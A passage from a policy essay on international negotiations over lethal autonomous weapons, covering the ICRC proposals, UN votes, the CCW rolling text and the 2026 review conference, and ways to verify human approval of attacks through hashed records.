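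The declaration also became weaker in two ways between February and November of that year. Under the February version, states should "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. The November version dropped "publish", though endorsing states also undertook to make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out. A government could meet the November commitment to disclosure with a one-page statement. The November version also left out the February sentence on human control of nuclear decisions. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

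In October 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias. Under the responsibility principle, they promise to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to keep "clear human responsibility". Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system. With 30 members at the time, including the United States and Turkey, which makes attack drones, the alliance was unlikely to agree on anything much stricter. The principles support, at most, requiring a human to approve a weapon's deployment, because a commander can be clearly responsible for a weapon without knowing what it will attack.

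### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty limiting autonomous weapons based on what they attack. Its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed wording for two additions to the text then under negotiation.

The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which is also based on what sets off the weapon. The ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

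A weapon that searches for tanks would remain legal under this ban even though tanks have crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle. The ban would clearly cover the ten Ukrainian drones that, according to their maker, attacked everyone they detected near Bakhmut. A soldier could still fire a guided missile at a person he had chosen himself.

The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the strike. A weapon searching for buses would be unlikely to detect that change. The rule reduces this kind of mistake because objects such as missile launchers don't switch to civilian use. A weapon might still confuse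 a milk tanker with a missile launcher, and the rule leaves that risk to testing.

Both additions are much closer to clear-cut rules than "meaningful human control". An inspector could check whether a weapon's software can recognise people or buses. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian drone was supposed to pick out a propane tank at a gas station, and such a tank isn't military by nature. The second rule would have forbidden the attack if operators had sent the drone to look for any such tank, but if they had chosen that particular tank, they could argue that they had selected the target themselves and that the rule didn't apply.

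The ICRC would require approval of each target in attacks on people, but would allow attacks on military objects without it, provided that the weapon's effects can be anticipated and limited. This fits the evidence on jamming and missile defence better than a single rule for every target, because requiring approval of each target hampers forces most in those cases, and the targets are usually equipment. But an army fighting infantry in a jammed valley would lose the ability to search for them, which Ukraine or Russia might consider unacceptable.

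### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In the first, it asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In the second, it set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the Geneva talks. The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of resolutions in 2024 that deals with military AI more broadly, and so also covers decision-support software.

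Support for the autonomous weapons resolutions has been large and has changed little. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 did, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia voted against the resolutions in all three years from 2023 to 2025. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025.

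These votes are good evidence that most governments want the subject on the agenda. They are much weaker evidence that the same governments would accept a rule on their own forces, since a yes vote does not bind them. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

### The rolling text

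The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states later added a ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed the experts to write the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing that there would be one.

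The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it over three years that included 30 days of formal meetings. The text follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. In a campaign paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote, "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons."

According to the ICRC's working paper, the first tier of the July 2026 draft included a ban on any use of a weapon whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A drone that searched a whole front all summer would probably break this rule, because nobody could foresee which civilians it would meet. A drone that searched an empty valley for an hour would fall under the second tier. Its users would have to exercise human judgement and control through four specific measures, and its developers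 would have to test it in realistic and varied surroundings and show that it was adequately predictable and reliable.

The July draft came close to bounded approval, but its limits depended on the circumstances. It dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature that earlier versions had contained, and it did not ban targeting people. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, observed that some delegations at the March session had resisted even the idea of human control.

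On September 4 the group adopted its final report by consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

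Its most useful achievement is a shared definition, the first description of the weapons under debate that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted. The definition covers any weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Directive 3000.09 leaves it unclear whether a missile and the server software that picks its target form one weapon system. Under the Geneva text's definition they do, because they plainly operate together.

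The lawyer Aurel Sari worries that the new wording covers too much. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), he explains that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". This excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery when the battery can fire without it. In a network where any sensor might supply the data for an attack, the new wording could make each sensor part of an autonomous weapon because it is *capable* of contributing. States might then have to review every sensor for legality. The chair had told delegates on August 31 that the new wording meant the same as the old. Sari's objection seems right as a matter of language, and a future text could address it by covering only components that take part in choosing or attacking a target.

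The phrase "intervention by a human being operating the system" is also ambiguous. It more naturally means intervention after activation, but a government could argue that an operator intervenes by switching the weapon on, in which case hardly any weapon would meet the definition. Delegates spent much of their September 2025 session on one verb in the definition, "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, so they will probably argue over this phrase too.

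### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The CCW's members met for their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from November 16, 2026. A dispute over observers' rights delayed the opening, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the delay to Russia. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to begin negotiating a binding protocol at once.

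The UN arms conference did not agree on a treaty mandate for autonomous weapons. On November 21 it gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. It postponed deciding whether this will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. A day earlier, Bessent had described Trump's agreement with Xi on human involvement, so the American government was endorsing the idea in general while opposing a treaty that would define it.

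The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are reasonable. The mandate has moved from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself, which is progress on paper. But any member can still insist in 2028 that the result be voluntary, and the experts could spend two years working on a text that their governments never intended to follow. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation wouldn't settle the open issues.

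Campaigners' counts of support can make a treaty look closer than it is. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August. At the conference in November it counted 98, which JURIST describes as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Over 70 had accepted the rolling text as a basis for negotiations. These counts measure different things, and the coalition has a reason to count generously because it wants a treaty. Even a perfect count would matter little under a consensus rule. In September the funding group Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents, and any one of them could have blocked the mandate.

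A binding protocol is several years away. It would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it, and only for states that joined. The blinding-laser protocol took two years and nine months from adoption to entry into force. If members adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and it took as long, it would enter into force in the autumn of 2031.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine ban did. They could then include the ban on targeting people without having to argue with Russia. Most of the countries that build the weapons would not join, at least initially. The treaty might still be useful if it defined what counts as a human decision, because other states could later join it or copy its text. The argument for staying in the CCW is that a weak rule that binds Russia, China and the United States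 could prevent more harm than a strong one that binds Austria and Ireland. This is true only if the weak rule forbids something those three countries would otherwise do.

### Whether going first influences others

Governments readily copy each other's language on human control. The Pentagon called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2012. NATO's 2021 principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", Britain's 2022 policy uses "context-appropriate human involvement", and delegates in Geneva debated "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The others probably took the idea from the United States, given how closely these militaries work together, though the similar wording doesn't prove it. The standard didn't require any state to give up a weapon, so its spread is weak evidence about whether a more demanding rule would spread.

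Human control of nuclear launch is a better precedent. The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The United States urged other states to do the same in February 2023, and President Xi affirmed a narrower version with President Biden in November 2024. In this case, the three governments' commitment did come before a rival's statement. But China, like those governments, had to give up little to make the commitment, and Russia has not made it.

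There is some evidence that support for negotiations is growing among willing states. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, over 70 countries agreed. The United States has had limited influence in the other direction, since very few governments followed it when it turned against the General Assembly resolution.

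A state that unilaterally required human approval of targets would be most likely to persuade its allies, because they fight alongside it, share targets with it and may need to show its officers who approved an attack. It could also write the requirement into its arms export agreements. An American law would do more than further appeals from Austria, because smaller allies can now point out that the largest Western military hasn't accepted such a rule. Rivals would be harder to persuade. If American drones had to wait for approval, Russian commanders might follow the example or try to exploit the delay.

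A government can limit the risk by making only part of the commitment unconditional. Whatever other states do, it can keep logs, publish its protocols and refuse to build drones that hunt people, because these measures either protect its reputation or do little to weaken it in battle. It could offer to have a person approve each attack on a vehicle or radar on the condition that its rivals do the same. But this offer is useful only if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

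### Checking software between states

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted and measured physical objects, such as missile silos and launchers, some of which satellites can photograph. Software is harder to verify because two otherwise identical drones may follow different rules depending on a setting. An army can change that setting on every drone in an afternoon, so an inspector who examined the code one day couldn't confirm that it was the same the next.

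A drone's hardware offers some evidence of whether a human approves its attacks. A drone with no antenna and no cable can't receive approval after launch, so if it also carries software that recognises people, that suggests it can attack them without a human decision. A working antenna doesn't show that a human is in control, because the drone may attack without using it. Wreckage can reveal more, as the unencrypted minicomputer in Zaporizhzhia did, but Russia could prevent this by encrypting the next one. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a drone that keeps attacking under heavy jamming may be choosing its own targets or finishing an attack on a truck that an operator picked before the link failed.

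Records are more promising. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states keep tamper-proof evidence of each attack and give an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The method could work like this:

1. At the time of an attack, the army records who approved it, what was on the officer's screen and what the weapon's sensors saw.
2. A standard program turns the day's records into a *hash*, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one letter of the records. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the records.
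3. The army sends only the hash to the international body, which learns nothing about the attacks.
4. If another state later complains about one attack, the army shows the records to inspectors, who compute the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the records since that day.

The army would have to hand over the hash before it knew which attacks anyone would question. Leaving an embarrassing attack out of the log wouldn't help the army either, if the treaty treated any known attack without a record as a breach. Each record should have its own hash, so that inspectors can open one without seeing the others.

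A hash can't show that a record was true when it was made. An army could have software fill in an officer's name for every attack, and the false record would still match its hash. Inspectors would need to interview the officer, compare her shifts with the approvals in her name, and check the video against the damage on the ground. A state that controlled the officer and the ground could block all of these checks. States at war might also refuse to let inspectors in, or claim that the records had burned.

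The method would therefore work best between countries that mostly intend to comply and want to prove it, such as allies, or rivals at peace who are worried about a misunderstanding. It would catch some cheating by other countries and make large-scale cheating laborious, because thousands of invented decisions would have to agree with duty rosters, radio traffic and the memories of the people who supposedly made them. A state that broke the rule on only a few important days could probably get away with it. Arms control agreements have survived such undetected violations when a few of them wouldn't change who won a war. Whether that holds for autonomous weapons depends on how much an army gains by removing the human, which isn't yet clear from the fighting in Ukraine.
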